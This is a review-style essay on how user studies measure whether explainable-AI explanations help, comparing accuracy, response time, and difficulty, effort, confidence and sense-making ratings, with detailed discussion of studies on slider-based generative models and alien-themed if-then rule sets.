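# Judging explanations by users' difficulty, confidence and correctness, and the limits of end-of-study questionnaires

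## What is measured, and when

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It produces explanations such as a heat map over an image, a list of the facts behind an answer, or a sentence about what a program will do next. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers run user studies. They can test what people are able to do after seeing the explanation, time them while they do it, or ask how difficult and clear they found it and how certain they felt. These measures often give conflicting results. Findings on trust, usability, understanding and performance also vary from study to study. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a 2024 survey in which Rong and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to differences in method. Two easily overlooked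 differences are the exact question people answer and when in the session they answer it.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates when each measurement is taken in a typical session. The study recruited 100 people online and asked them to identify which of four goals the researchers had trained a program to pursue in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. After giving consent, each participant answers two questions about the instructions, and anyone who misses both cannot continue. The participant then reads about one kind of explanation, such as a short video of the program in a similar situation during its training, and answers a question to check that they understand what it shows.

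The participant then answers four test questions. For each one, they pick a goal and rate their confidence while a hidden timer runs. After the fourth question, they rate their overall confidence for the block, how easy the goals were to identify, and how well they understood the explanation. Each participant completes four blocks, each with a different kind of explanation, in an order that varies between participants. The median participant took about 14 minutes. Many studies add a final questionnaire about the whole session.

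### What it means for an explanation to help

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that explainable AI research aims at understanding without clearly defining it. The most workable proposal defines it by what a person can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue for this using the example of an AI system that ranks job applicants. A careers consultant who can say in advance that an applicant called April will rank well can predict the system. April, if rejected, needs to judge whether the ranking was unreasonable, for instance because it relied on a protected attribute. Someone who can describe which parts of an application affect the ranking, and how, can explain the system. Speith and colleagues also list changing a system and designing one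 from scratch, though they know of no user study that tests the ability to design one.

On this view, an explanation aids understanding if people who have seen it are better than people who have not at predicting the system's output, noticing when the output is wrong, making a decision with the system's help, or stating the rule behind its outputs. The comparison group matters because people can learn to predict a system just by watching enough inputs and outputs. A common test of prediction is forward simulation, in which participants use the explanation to predict an output. Researchers can seldom study the real decision the explanation is meant to support, so they usually substitute a simplified one, called a proxy task.

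Better decisions are probably the weakest evidence of understanding among these measures. A manager who copies the ranking of an accurate system will decide well without understanding the system. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) contains the same objection, that success at the practical task need not correspond to understanding. But better decisions are often why people want an explanation in the first place.

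These measures don't show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what drives the system. Some papers call this property the explanation's correctness, but here correctness refers only to the user's answers. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) separates faithfulness from persuasiveness with a thought experiment in which a convincing explanation stays the same but the system behind it is replaced with one that works differently. Readers would find the explanation just as convincing, although it would now be false.

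Satisfaction with an explanation is a separate measure, and in the experiments in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) it was only weakly related to test performance. Participants learned about a Social Security problem that was new to them. Some received placebic explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful content, and reported being satisfied with them. The test results, not the satisfaction ratings, showed which explanations people could act on.

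In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people predicted the outputs of a program that labels text as positive or negative. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt to them, but not how accurately they predicted its outputs. Making the program more random worsened their predictions but did not make it feel less predictable. Still, people who felt better able to predict the program tended to predict it better, while those who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. Asking people how well they can do a specific task therefore seems to be a better guide to their performance than asking how much they trust the program.

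### The measures

**User accuracy** is the share of test questions that a participant answers correctly. It is hard to interpret without the rate expected from guessing. That rate is 25% in the Ms. Pac-Man study, so a score of 50% shows that the explanation helped participants. If each question had only two options, the same score would be no better than guessing.

**Response time** is how long a participant takes to answer a question. Participants provide it without extra effort, but it is hard to interpret because a quick answer can come from someone who understands immediately or from someone who has given up. A long response time may also include a break. Towers and colleagues cut off times at 60 seconds in their analysis, and the software behind *Interactive Reconstruction* paused its countdown whenever a user had been inactive for three seconds.

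A **difficulty rating** records how hard a person found the task. The best-known version is the Single Ease Question (SEQ), one item on a seven-point scale from very difficult to very easy. A **mental effort rating** records how much effort the person put in. Fred Paas's 1992 scale is the usual one in education research, with nine points from "very, very low" to "very, very high" mental effort. By effort, Paas meant the mental capacity a person actually gives to the task, according to *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues, 2012). The two ratings can differ. For example, someone who gives up on a hopeless question after five seconds can truthfully call it very hard and report almost no effort.

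A **confidence rating** is how certain a person says they are that their answer is right. Towers and colleagues used a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident", and participants in *Interactive Reconstruction* rated their agreement with "I'm confident I'm right". Each rating belongs to a particular answer, so researchers can check whether confidence matched correctness, and several formulas exist for this.

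**Sense-making ratings** are about the explanation or the system instead of the answer, and their wording varies a lot. Participants in *Interactive Reconstruction* agreed or disagreed that "The dial makes sense", where a dial is one of the controls of an image-generating model. The Ms. Pac-Man study used a scale from "Did Not Understand At All" to "Completely Understood". In both cases participants are reporting a feeling of understanding, which can be inflated. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people systematically overrate how well they can explain everyday objects.

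Most ratings of this kind consist of a single sentence written for the particular study. Researchers can't tell how strongly a single item relates to what it is supposed to measure, but with several items they can at least check whether the answers are consistent. The 2026 predictability scale from Schuff and colleagues has six items, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," selected from a pool of 60.

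The longest-established of the multi-item questionnaires is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s to measure workload. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes the full procedure. The participant goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales, picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the load, and then rates each scale from 0 to 100. The number of times a scale wins is its weight:

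overall load = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) / 15

Suppose a participant working at a computer rates mental demand at 80, effort at 60, frustration at 50, performance at 40, time pressure at 20 and physical demand at 5, with respective weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted load is 890/15, or about 59. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons that produce the weights and take the plain average, the "raw" TLX, which here is 42.5, so a reader has to know which version a study used. The mental demand item also combines things that single-question measures separate. In the wording that the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) reproduces, people give one rating for both how much thinking, calculating and remembering the task required and whether it was "easy or demanding, simple or complex, exacting or forgiving".

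### Immediate, stage and end-of-study ratings

Papers use "post-task" for ratings taken at different points in a study, which can be twenty minutes apart. In usability research, where people try out software, a "post-task" question comes right after each task and a "post-test" questionnaire comes at the end. Elsewhere, "task" can mean the entire session, so participants fill in a "post-task questionnaire" only once, at the end.

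Three plainer terms avoid this. An immediate rating follows a single question or task, like the confidence ratings in the Ms. Pac-Man study. A stage rating follows a block of questions about one explanation or one model, like the ratings of ease and understanding in the same study. An end-of-study rating comes once, after all the tasks. Cognitive load researchers call this a delayed rating. Van Gog and colleagues found that both the timing and the frequency of effort ratings change the results.

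The 2022 study by Schuff and colleagues combined immediate and end-of-study ratings. Each of its 75 participants saw 25 questions answered by one of 15 systems, which pointed to sentences from Wikipedia as support for their answers. Ten of the systems were real entries on a public leaderboard, and the researchers built the other five from right and random answers. After every question, participants rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was right, whether it helped them see how the system had arrived at it, and whether they thought the answer was right. The software also timed them. A questionnaire at the end covered usability and, on the Paas scale, mental effort. Since each participant saw only one system, these end-of-study ratings were also ratings of that system.

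In a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, the end-of-study usability rating was grouped with the two immediate ratings of the explanation. Time was barely related to any of them. This is only mildly reassuring about the final questionnaire, because there were five participants per system. The design also has a weakness that is common in this literature. The effort and explanation ratings differed in both what people rated and when they rated it, so if the two had disagreed, nobody could have said which difference was responsible. People also use such scales in their own ways, as one participant's comment illustrates: "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true."

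### Where the single difficulty question came from

The SEQ descends from a three-item questionnaire that Jim Lewis and colleagues developed at IBM in 1988. In 2006 Tedesco and Tullis compared several ways of rating a task and got the best results from a single five-point item. Most users of the question cite a 2009 study by Sauro and Dumas, *Comparison of Three One-Question, Post-Task Usability Questionnaires*, in which 26 people carried out the same five tasks, such as filing an expense report, in two versions of a travel and expenses program. Participants watched a demonstration of each task, did it, and gave one rating. They went through everything at least twice, and a third time if the session allowed.

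The rating took one of three forms. The first was a seven-point item from "Very Easy" to "Very Difficult". The second was the Subjective Mental Effort Questionnaire (SMEQ), a slider from 0 to 150 whose labels, despite the name, run from "Not at all hard to do" to "Tremendously hard to do". For the third, magnitude estimation, participants gave any positive number relative to a trivial task worth 10, so that 20 meant twice as hard. At the end they filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-item questionnaire, for each product. These are the sizes of the correlations, without their direction:

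| Rating | Final SUS score | Task time | Completion | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point item | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| SMEQ slider | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The strong correlations in the time column come from only ten points, the averages for five tasks in two products, and averaging removes the disagreement between individuals. The last two columns, for completion and errors, contain impossible figures. Across the same ten points, the seven-point item and the slider correlated at 0.94 with each other, so they cannot correlate with completion at 0.22 and 0.88. If the slider's correlation is 0.88, the seven-point item's must be at least about 0.67. The error column has the same problem. There was a mistake in the calculation or the printing, so neither column should be used as evidence.

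Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* reports a correlation of 0.51 between task completion and the ratings users give right after a task, from an earlier analysis with Lewis of many usability tests. In an enlarged version of that collection, users gave the best possible rating after 14% of 5,594 failed attempts. Sauro says one major reason is that people do not always know they have failed. This matters for explanations too, because a person who has misread a heat map usually gets no sign of it.

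Sauro and Dumas did show convincingly that asking after each task is useful in practice. The final SUS scores clearly showed that one product was worse, but not where its problems were, while the task ratings pointed to the first two tasks. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their data, the ratings did not reliably distinguish the products until the samples included ten to twelve people, and magnitude estimation levelled off at a detection rate of around 60%. Participants never became comfortable with the ratio judgments that magnitude estimation requires, and mostly gave numbers near 10.

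SEQ scores can't be compared across papers without checking the direction of the scale. Sauro and Lewis report in *The Evolution of the Single Ease Question (SEQ)* that the 2009 version ran from easy to difficult to match the other two scales, so a high score meant a hard task. The direction was switched back when the item got its name in 2010, and 7 has meant very easy in the standard version ever since. But *Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) used the SEQ with 7 as the hard end. A score of 5.5 in that study therefore means that people found the task difficult, although the same score is about average for tasks in the benchmarks of MeasuringU, Sauro's research firm. Reversing the scale doesn't seem to distort the ratings, since a 2022 experiment found no significant difference in average scores between the two orders. Subtracting a score from 8 converts one version to the other.

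### Checking a measure against a known difference

The main way to check whether a rating tracks clarity is to apply it to two things already known to differ in clarity and see whether it separates them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrated this kind of known-difference test with a scale of attitudes towards the church. The scale's makers had shown that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, but if the two groups had scored the same, there would have been strong reason to doubt the scale. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match, and a scale that sorted the groups perfectly would also have been suspect, because some people who attend church are lukewarm about it.

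It is hard to find a pair of explanations whose difference is beyond dispute. *Interactive Reconstruction* addresses this by generating artificial data from known properties, such as size and horizontal position. In one model each control changes a single property, while in a second model every control changes several at once. A measure of understanding should distinguish the two models.

The expenses study includes a small, informal version of the same check, comparing ratings with task time. On four of the five tasks, people were clearly slower with one product than with the other. On the remaining task, finding an old report, times hardly differed. The seven-point item and the slider showed a difference on exactly those four tasks. Magnitude estimation missed the difference on two of them, including the one with the widest gap in time, 123 seconds against 61.

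If a rating fails this test with enough participants, which on Sauro and Dumas's figures means more than ten, that is strong evidence against it. A pass is weaker evidence, because the two things compared may differ in length or familiarity as well as in clarity, and a rating that can distinguish a transparent model from a hopeless one may still be too imprecise to choose between two decent explanations.

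## A test with known answers: clear and obscure image models

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Andrew Ross, Nina Chen and colleagues at Harvard built models that differed in clarity by design, then checked which measures could detect the difference. Answers to the standard difficulty question identified the clear model after one task, but sometimes favoured the obscure one after a different task.

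These generative models produce data, in this case small pictures and curves. Each model turns a short list of numbers into an output, and a user can change each number with a slider and see how the output changes. Each slider changes a single property in a clear model and several at once in a tangled one. Researchers hope that such models will reveal the main ways in which scientific and medical data vary, but this requires people to be able to tell what the numbers stand for. The explanation being tested is the sliders themselves, or pictures of what they do.

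### Models of known clarity

Ross and colleagues used two artificial datasets, each with five known properties. The first, dSprites, contains black-and-white images of a single shape, which vary in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The researchers made the second, Sinelines, themselves. It contains curves of 64 points, and each curve is a straight line plus a wave:

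x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

Here x_t is the height of the curve at time t, z₁ is the slope of the line, and z₂ is its starting height. The other three numbers are the wave's amplitude, its frequency and its phase, which is where in the cycle the wave begins.

The clear model has one slider for each of the five properties. For Sinelines it is the formula above, and for dSprites it is a neural network that learned to draw images from the true values. The tangled model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each example into five numbers and rebuild it from them. Its training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the numbers need not each stand for a single property. A third model, the variational autoencoder, adds a training penalty that tends to bring each number closer to standing for a single property.

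A model is disentangled when each of its numbers matches exactly one true property, and such a model scores 1 on a standard measure of disentanglement. The tangled model scored 0.14 on dSprites and 0.21 on Sinelines, and the variational autoencoder scored 0.40 on both.

Computing that score involves no people, so a mathematically tidy model could still be hard to understand. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore treats tidiness and ease of understanding as separate concepts, although its measurements show a strong relation between them. Ross and colleagues checked their assumption with three graduate students who thought aloud as they worked. One of them named all five sliders of the clear dSprites model on the first question, but could not say what the tangled model's sliders did. This is good support for the overall ranking,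 but it doesn't guarantee that every slider of the clear model is easy to read.

### Rebuilding a target with sliders

Each question in the slider task starts with two random settings of the five numbers, and the software draws the output for both. One output is the target, and the participant moves the sliders to make the other match it. The screen constantly shows how closely the two match, as a percentage. A participant solves the question by reaching 90%, and may skip it after actively trying for 30 seconds.

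For Sinelines, the percentage is the share of the 64 points at which the two curves are within 0.5 of each other, so at most six points can differ by more than 0.5 in a solved curve. The dSprites formula counts differences relative to the bright pixels only, because most of every image is black background and any two images would match at almost every pixel.

The main score was the completion rate, the share of questions solved, which measures user accuracy in this task. The software also recorded the time taken, the distance the sliders moved, and the error summed over the whole attempt, which is smaller for participants who go straight to the target than for those who wander. After five questions about one model, participants rated its difficulty on the Single Ease Question, where 7 was the hardest, and then moved on to the next model.

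### Guessing a hidden value from examples

The guessing task is closer to the usual test of an explanation, in which people study some examples and then answer multiple-choice questions. The participant sees one output and judges whether a particular number used to generate it is low, medium or high. Another part of the screen shows how that number affects the output. The exemplar version shows eight outputs each for low, medium and high values. The traversal version shows five rows of seven outputs, with the number rising from left to right in each row. Random guessing would score 33%.

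Participants answered two questions about each of the five numbers and learned the right answer after each question. They also rated their confidence and whether "the dial" made sense, both from 1 to 5. After the ten questions about a model, they answered the same difficulty question as in the slider task.

Ross and colleagues deliberately gave the guessing task features they expected to hinder understanding. It shows each number separately, keeps the examples apart from the question, and gives feedback only after an answer. The task's failure shows that a plausible-looking test can go wrong, but not which of these features caused it.

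### The same question after two tasks

Fifteen online workers did each version of each task on each dataset, 90 people in total. Everyone saw all three models in random order, so the same people can be compared across models. Comparisons between tasks involve different people.

| Task and dataset | Score, clear | Score, tangled | Difficulty, clear | Difficulty, tangled | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
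| Sliders, dSprites | 0.75 | 0.15 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Sliders, Sinelines | 0.83 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Guessing from exemplars, dSprites | 0.75 | 0.61 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Guessing from exemplars, Sinelines | 0.65 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 4.5 | −0.6 |

The last column puts the difference in difficulty on a common scale by dividing it by the typical spread of the ratings:

gap = (mean for tangled − mean for clear) / √((SD² for tangled + SD² for clear) / 2)

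For the slider task on Sinelines, the mean difficulty rating is 5.87 for the tangled model and 4.00 for the clear one, with standard deviations of 1.67 and 1.71. The gap is therefore 1.87/1.69, or 1.1. A positive gap means that people found the tangled model harder, as expected if the rating tracks clarity.

The 2.4 for dSprites somewhat overstates the difference. For 15 people's ratings of the tangled model to average 6.93, 14 must have given it a 7 and one a 6, so those ratings had almost no spread. Dividing by the spread for the clear model alone gives 1.7, which is still a large difference.

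In the guessing task, the difficulty rating worked moderately well on dSprites, but on Sinelines the difference was in the wrong direction. The rating did worse in the traversal version, with gaps of about 0.3 on dSprites and −0.9 on Sinelines. The wording of the question and the models were the same throughout, so whether the rating passed the known-difference test depended on the task people had just done.

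Participants in the guessing task rated its difficulty accurately. In every row of the table, they gave the higher difficulty rating to the model on which they scored worse. The tangled Sinelines model produced easier questions, and people rated them as easier. But in this case the difficulty of the task was a poor indication of the model's clarity, and a difficulty rating can't measure clarity better than the task it refers to.

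The confidence and sense-making ratings failed in a different way, because they were nearly the same for both models. With exemplars, average confidence on dSprites was 3.99 for the tangled model and 3.95 for the clear one, and on Sinelines it was 3.87 and 3.89. Ratings of whether the dial made sense were 3.86 and 3.80 on dSprites, and 3.73 for both models on Sinelines. The ratings reflected neither the difference between the models nor the differences of 14 and 16 percentage points in participants' own accuracy. One likely reason is that participants in the guessing task never used a dial and had to judge whether it made sense from pictures of its effects alone.

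Even after the slider task, the difficulty ratings were only a rough guide to how well people did with each model. On Sinelines, people solved 63% of the questions with the variational autoencoder and 83% with the clear model, yet rated them almost equally hard, at 4.1 and 4.0. On dSprites, the variational autoencoder's difficulty rating of 6.2 was much closer to the tangled model's than to the clear model's, although its completion rate was 51%, compared with 15% for the tangled model.

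### Why accuracy favoured the tangled model

In the guessing task, the students who thought aloud mostly compared the output with the groups of examples and picked the group that looked most similar. Matching like this requires no understanding of the model, which explains part of the problem. One student first formed hypotheses about what each number meant, then dropped them as irrelevant to the answers.

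It also happened to work especially well for the tangled Sinelines model. The examples within its "low" group sometimes all looked much alike, as did those within its "high" group, so the right group was obvious at a glance.

Some of the clear model's properties are hard to read from a still picture. A rotation close to zero and one close to a full turn look nearly identical, but the right answers are "low" and "high". The square and the ellipse, two of the three shapes in dSprites, also look the same after half a turn, so for them "medium" can't be told apart from "low" or "high" either. The phase of a wave is circular in the same way. Accuracy fell to around 33%, the level of guessing, on such properties and rose to nearly 100% on shape, size and slope.

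Sinelines has further ambiguities, which follow from its formula. If the amplitude z₃ is close to zero, changing the frequency has almost no effect. If the frequency z₄ is very low, sin(z₄t + z₅) is approximately the straight line sin z₅ + z₄t cos z₅ over the visible stretch, so a larger amplitude looks like a different slope or starting height. Someone who understood the formula perfectly would still get these questions wrong.

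The slider task avoids this because it scores the output rather than the slider positions. If two settings produce the same picture, either is a correct answer.

The layout of the examples also affected accuracy. In the traversal version, people struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, and answered almost perfectly on vertical position. With exemplars, accuracy was in between for both. Nothing about the model differs between horizontal and vertical position, so the display accounted for a large part of those scores.

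Tests in which people guess from examples can be made harder. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants see 18 images that strongly activate one unit of an image-recognition network, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The researchers can increase the difficulty by picking new images with less extreme effects, so that participants need a more general understanding of what the unit responds to. Ross and colleagues drew their "low" and "high" cases from the far ends of each range, where matching is easiest. Less extreme cases might have made matching less effective, but would not have removed the symmetries.

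### Understanding or just a faster search?

People can also solve the slider task without understanding what the sliders do. They can move one slider while watching the percentage, stop when it peaks, then move to the next. This method works best when the sliders don't interfere with each other, which is what makes the clear model clear. So a participant who never learned what any slider did might still solve more questions with the clear model than with the obscure one.

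Ross and colleagues discuss a related objection, that some models have a smaller range of outputs, which makes it easier to reach the target by chance. Their results are mostly evidence against it. The clear Sinelines model can produce every curve in the data exactly, and people still solved the most questions with it.

A second think-aloud study gives better evidence that people understood the clear models. Ten students worked with MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the true properties behind handwriting, so this time the researchers had to predict how the models would rank. They expected the clearest to be a model trained with the digits' labels, which had buttons for choosing the digit and sliders for the writing style. The other two were an autoencoder and a model whose training pushed its numbers toward statistical independence. Half the students had five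 sliders and half had ten.

After each model, the students rated how much they agreed that they had understood what many of the dimensions meant. With five sliders, the average was 3.6 out of 5 for the model with digit buttons and 1.4 for the autoencoder. A sense-making rating therefore distinguished the models after the slider task but not after the guessing task. The wording, data and participants also differed, so the task may not fully explain the different results.

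People often feel that they understand more than they do, so Ross and colleagues also let the students label the sliders. On average, only 20% managed to label the autoencoder's sliders. Students working separately labelled the digit buttons "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit", and they also agreed on labels for several of the style sliders. This agreement is hard to explain as an illusion of understanding.

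In the larger online experiments, Ross and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the questions about each model. People always did better in the second half with the clear models, including the one with digit buttons, and often did worse with the autoencoders. This is another hint that people were not relying on blind search alone, which would not obviously improve with practice on one model and get worse on another.

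With the live percentage, however, people could ignore what the sliders meant. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) therefore removed it when adapting the task to pictures of faces. Each of the 138 participants used both plain sliders and sliders with small preview images, with between one and ten sliders at a time. The previews did not significantly change accuracy, completion time or any of the ratings, but with them people made an estimated 17% fewer slider movements and stopped simply trying the sliders from top to bottom. A record of people's actions can therefore show differences between designs that scores and ratings do not.

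### Why giving up can feel easy

In the MNIST sessions, the students also filled in four of the NASA-TLX workload scales after each model. Effort ratings differed less clearly between the models than ratings of frustration, understanding and performance. The students' comments explain this result, which is surprising if an obscure model makes people work harder.

When students understood the sliders, they picked one they knew, had an idea of which way to move it, and often needed only one pass through the list. With the autoencoder, one student tried hard to find meaning in the sliders, failed, and reluctantly settled for fiddling with them. Another found fiddling "less mentally demanding" than trying to understand the sliders, and said that a person could "hold a conversation" while doing it. Users can therefore report low effort either because they find the model obvious or because they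 have stopped trying to make sense of it.

A theory of motivation predicts the same pattern. In *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, Gendolla (2025) reviews evidence that people put in more effort as a task gets harder, until success seems impossible or not worth the effort, and then their effort drops sharply. Over 150 published studies support the theory's basic predictions with heart and blood pressure measurements. These measurements concern the effort people actually exert, and Gendolla warns that self-reports are ambiguous and can differ from it. The theory therefore makes the students' accounts more plausible, but it doesn't show that effort ratings always fall when people give up.

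Dang and colleagues found that effort ratings kept rising as they added sliders, but their main analysis excludes tasks that people skipped, which are where a drop in ratings would be most likely. For each type of slider, participants also did the seven tasks in order from fewest sliders to most, so tiredness could explain some of the rise within each set.

A second weakness of effort ratings is that they seem to depend heavily on who is answering. In *Metacognitive Ratings on Cognitive Tasks*, Torres and Toplak (2026) asked 80 children, about half of them with ADHD, to rate difficulty and effort after each of four cognitive tasks. The two ratings were uncorrelated. Children who reported trying hard on one task tended to report the same on the others, whereas difficulty ratings varied more with the task. Earlier studies found the two ratings to be strongly related, so the lack of correlation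 may not carry over to adults. But if effort ratings partly reflect a person's general habits, they will be a noisy way to compare explanations across different groups of people.

In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, participants rated difficulty as a substitute for effort, because the researchers suspected that people claim high effort to look cooperative and had found effort ratings insensitive in the past. Difficulty is a reasonable substitute while people keep trying, but not once they give up. Reading effort together with accuracy is safer, because low effort suggests a clear explanation when many answers are correct and giving up when few are.

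### How much weight the results can bear

The groups were small, with 15 people per condition online and five per number of sliders in the MNIST sessions. Based on the reported p-value, the true difference in difficulty between the two Sinelines models in the slider task could plausibly be about 0.9 to 2.8 points on the seven-point scale.

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 22 significant results, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.00011. The differences in completion rate between the clear and tangled models are significant at this threshold on both datasets. The difference in difficulty is significant on dSprites but not on Sinelines (p = 0.0007).

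The reversal in the guessing task also misses the threshold, with p = 0.003 for both accuracy and difficulty, but there are good reasons to believe it. A separate group of 15 people, who saw the traversal version, also rated the tangled Sinelines model as easier, and the quirks of the examples explain how this could happen.

Exclusions are a bigger problem in the online MNIST experiment, where each person saw only one model. The researchers kept only people who had solved at least one of seven questions, partly to remove participants who had given up and partly because some had not noticed that they could use the digit buttons. They kept 88% of the people who saw the ten-slider model with digit buttons but 42% of those who saw the ten-slider autoencoder, so they needed about 36 people to get 15 for the autoencoder.

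The people who struggled most with the autoencoder are therefore missing from its average difficulty rating. This may be why the rating was slightly lower with ten sliders (5.3) than with five (5.6), even though the accumulated error tripled. The difficulty ratings of the two ten-slider models differed by only about 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the five-slider versions. The ten-slider gap would probably have been larger without the exclusions.

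The completion rate in the slider task also depends on a similarity formula that people may not agree with. Eight of the ten students in the MNIST sessions said the percentage did not match how similar the digits looked to them. *LatentGandr* (2026), a pilot study in which 15 students rebuilt pictures of wild animals with two interfaces, found the same mismatch. Accuracy was similar for both interfaces, but some pictures with a worse measured distance looked closer to the target.

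In both of Ross and colleagues' tasks, participants knew how they had done before they rated the difficulty. They saw the percentage in one task and the correct answer in the other. Difficulty ratings may work less well in ordinary use, where people seldom get this feedback.

People also rated difficulty only once per stage of five or ten questions, so one rating covered both the clear model's easy questions about size and its nearly impossible ones about rotation. Ratings after each question might have exposed the faulty questions, and would have shown whether difficulty follows accuracy from one question to the next.

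Ross and colleagues also collected difficulty ratings on a five-point scale at the end of the study, when participants looked back at all three models. They left these out of their main analysis because participants said it was easy to forget the first model by then. The end-of-study ratings differ in the same directions as the stage ratings, but the standardised gaps are mostly smaller, at 1.2 and 1.1 for the slider task and 0.3 and −0.5 for guessing from exemplars. On dSprites, the final ratings for the slider task no longer distinguished the tangled model from the variational autoencoder, as both averaged 4.07. Since the order of the models was random, forgetting would reduce the differences without favouring any one model. The shorter scale could also have reduced them, so these figures can't separate the effect of waiting from that of changing the scale.

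## Response time: rule sets of rising complexity

Before the slider study, researchers ran two rounds of experiments at Harvard, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They showed people the rules that supposedly drove an AI system and made those rules more complicated in controlled ways. They timed every answer and asked for a rating straight after it. In the later round, participants gave the rating before they learned whether they were right, unlike in the slider and guessing tasks. As the rules became more complicated, answers generally became slower and ratings worse, while accuracy changed much less.

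### A sample rule set

The explanations are decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The researchers wrote them by hand to resemble the ones that machine learning produces. They made the rules about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. An example from Narayanan and colleagues, lightly repunctuated, describes what one alien wants to eat:

- weekend and raining → sad
- spinach or chocolate → gas, which this alien hates
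- sad → (vegetables and candy) or spices

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the system recommends spinach and a lollipop. The participant has to decide whether this is a good recommendation. The alien is sad, and a sad alien wants vegetables with candy. The meal fits that preference, but spinach gives this alien gas, so the answer is no. With carrots instead of spinach, the answer would be yes. A list on the screen shows which foods belong to each category, such as vegetables or candy.

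The researchers call "sad" a cognitive chunk, a new concept that one rule defines and another rule uses. Without it, a rule could go directly from "weekend and raining" to the food. The researchers call a concept explicit if it has a name and a line of its own, and implicit if each rule that uses it spells out its conditions instead.

### Designs and exclusions

Both teams varied the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts, and how often the relevant conditions appeared in the rules. They tested each kind of complexity in a separate experiment and ran each experiment twice, once about alien meals and once about alien medicine. Each person took part in only one experiment.

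Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person answered 10 or 12 questions like the one about spinach, and half of the recommendations were good. After each answer, people rated how easy the explanation was to follow, from 1 (hardest) to 10 (easiest). The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 people in the analysis.

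Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and added two tasks to the original yes-or-no task, which is called verification. In forward simulation, people saw the alien's situation and picked suitable foods or drugs. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one condition, such as "raining" to "snowing", would change whether the recommendation was good. The rating scale was reversed, so 1 meant very easy to use and 5 meant very hard.

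Only 367 of the 900 people remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The conference version of the study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), suggests that laypeople found the models and tasks hard because the researchers had designed them for expert users. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic, which makes large effects on accuracy less likely.

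### Time and ratings moved more than accuracy

The table shows the estimated effect of going from the simplest level to the most complex in the 2019 experiments. The first figure in each cell is for medicine and the second is for meals. The original accuracy results are in log-odds, so the last column converts them into percentage points for someone who would otherwise answer 85% of the questions correctly.

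| Change in the rules | Extra seconds | Rise in difficulty rating (1–5) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 lines | 9 / 8 | 0.4 / 0.4 | +3 / +1 |
| 2 to 5 terms in each rule's output | 7 / 5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | −6 / −5 |
| 1 to 5 new concepts | 24 / 24 | 0.7 / 1.0 | −2 / −2 |
| 2 to 5 repetitions of each condition | 6 / 3 | 0.2 / 0.2 | +1 / −2 |

New concepts had by far the largest effect on time. After a correction for the number of tests, they significantly affected both time and ratings in both settings. Lines and output terms also significantly affected ratings in both settings, but they significantly affected time only for medicine. The paper's text reverses this, but its table is clear. Repetition had no significant effect on any measure.

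None of the effects on accuracy were significant, but this does not show that complexity had no effect. The estimated drop in accuracy from longer outputs was five or six points in both settings, which would matter to most people who design explanations.

Accuracy may have fallen more in the 2018 study than Narayanan and colleagues suggest. They describe the changes as small and mostly not significant, and report −0.012 and −0.017 per extra line as logistic regression weights, which would make the effects negligible. However, the reported p-values are far too small for logistic weights of that size with this many answers. They do fit if the figures are changes in the share of correct answers. In that case, going from 2 to 10 lines lowered accuracy by about 9 points for meals and 14 points for medicine. The 2019 experiments did not find this drop, perhaps because their screening removed far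 more people.

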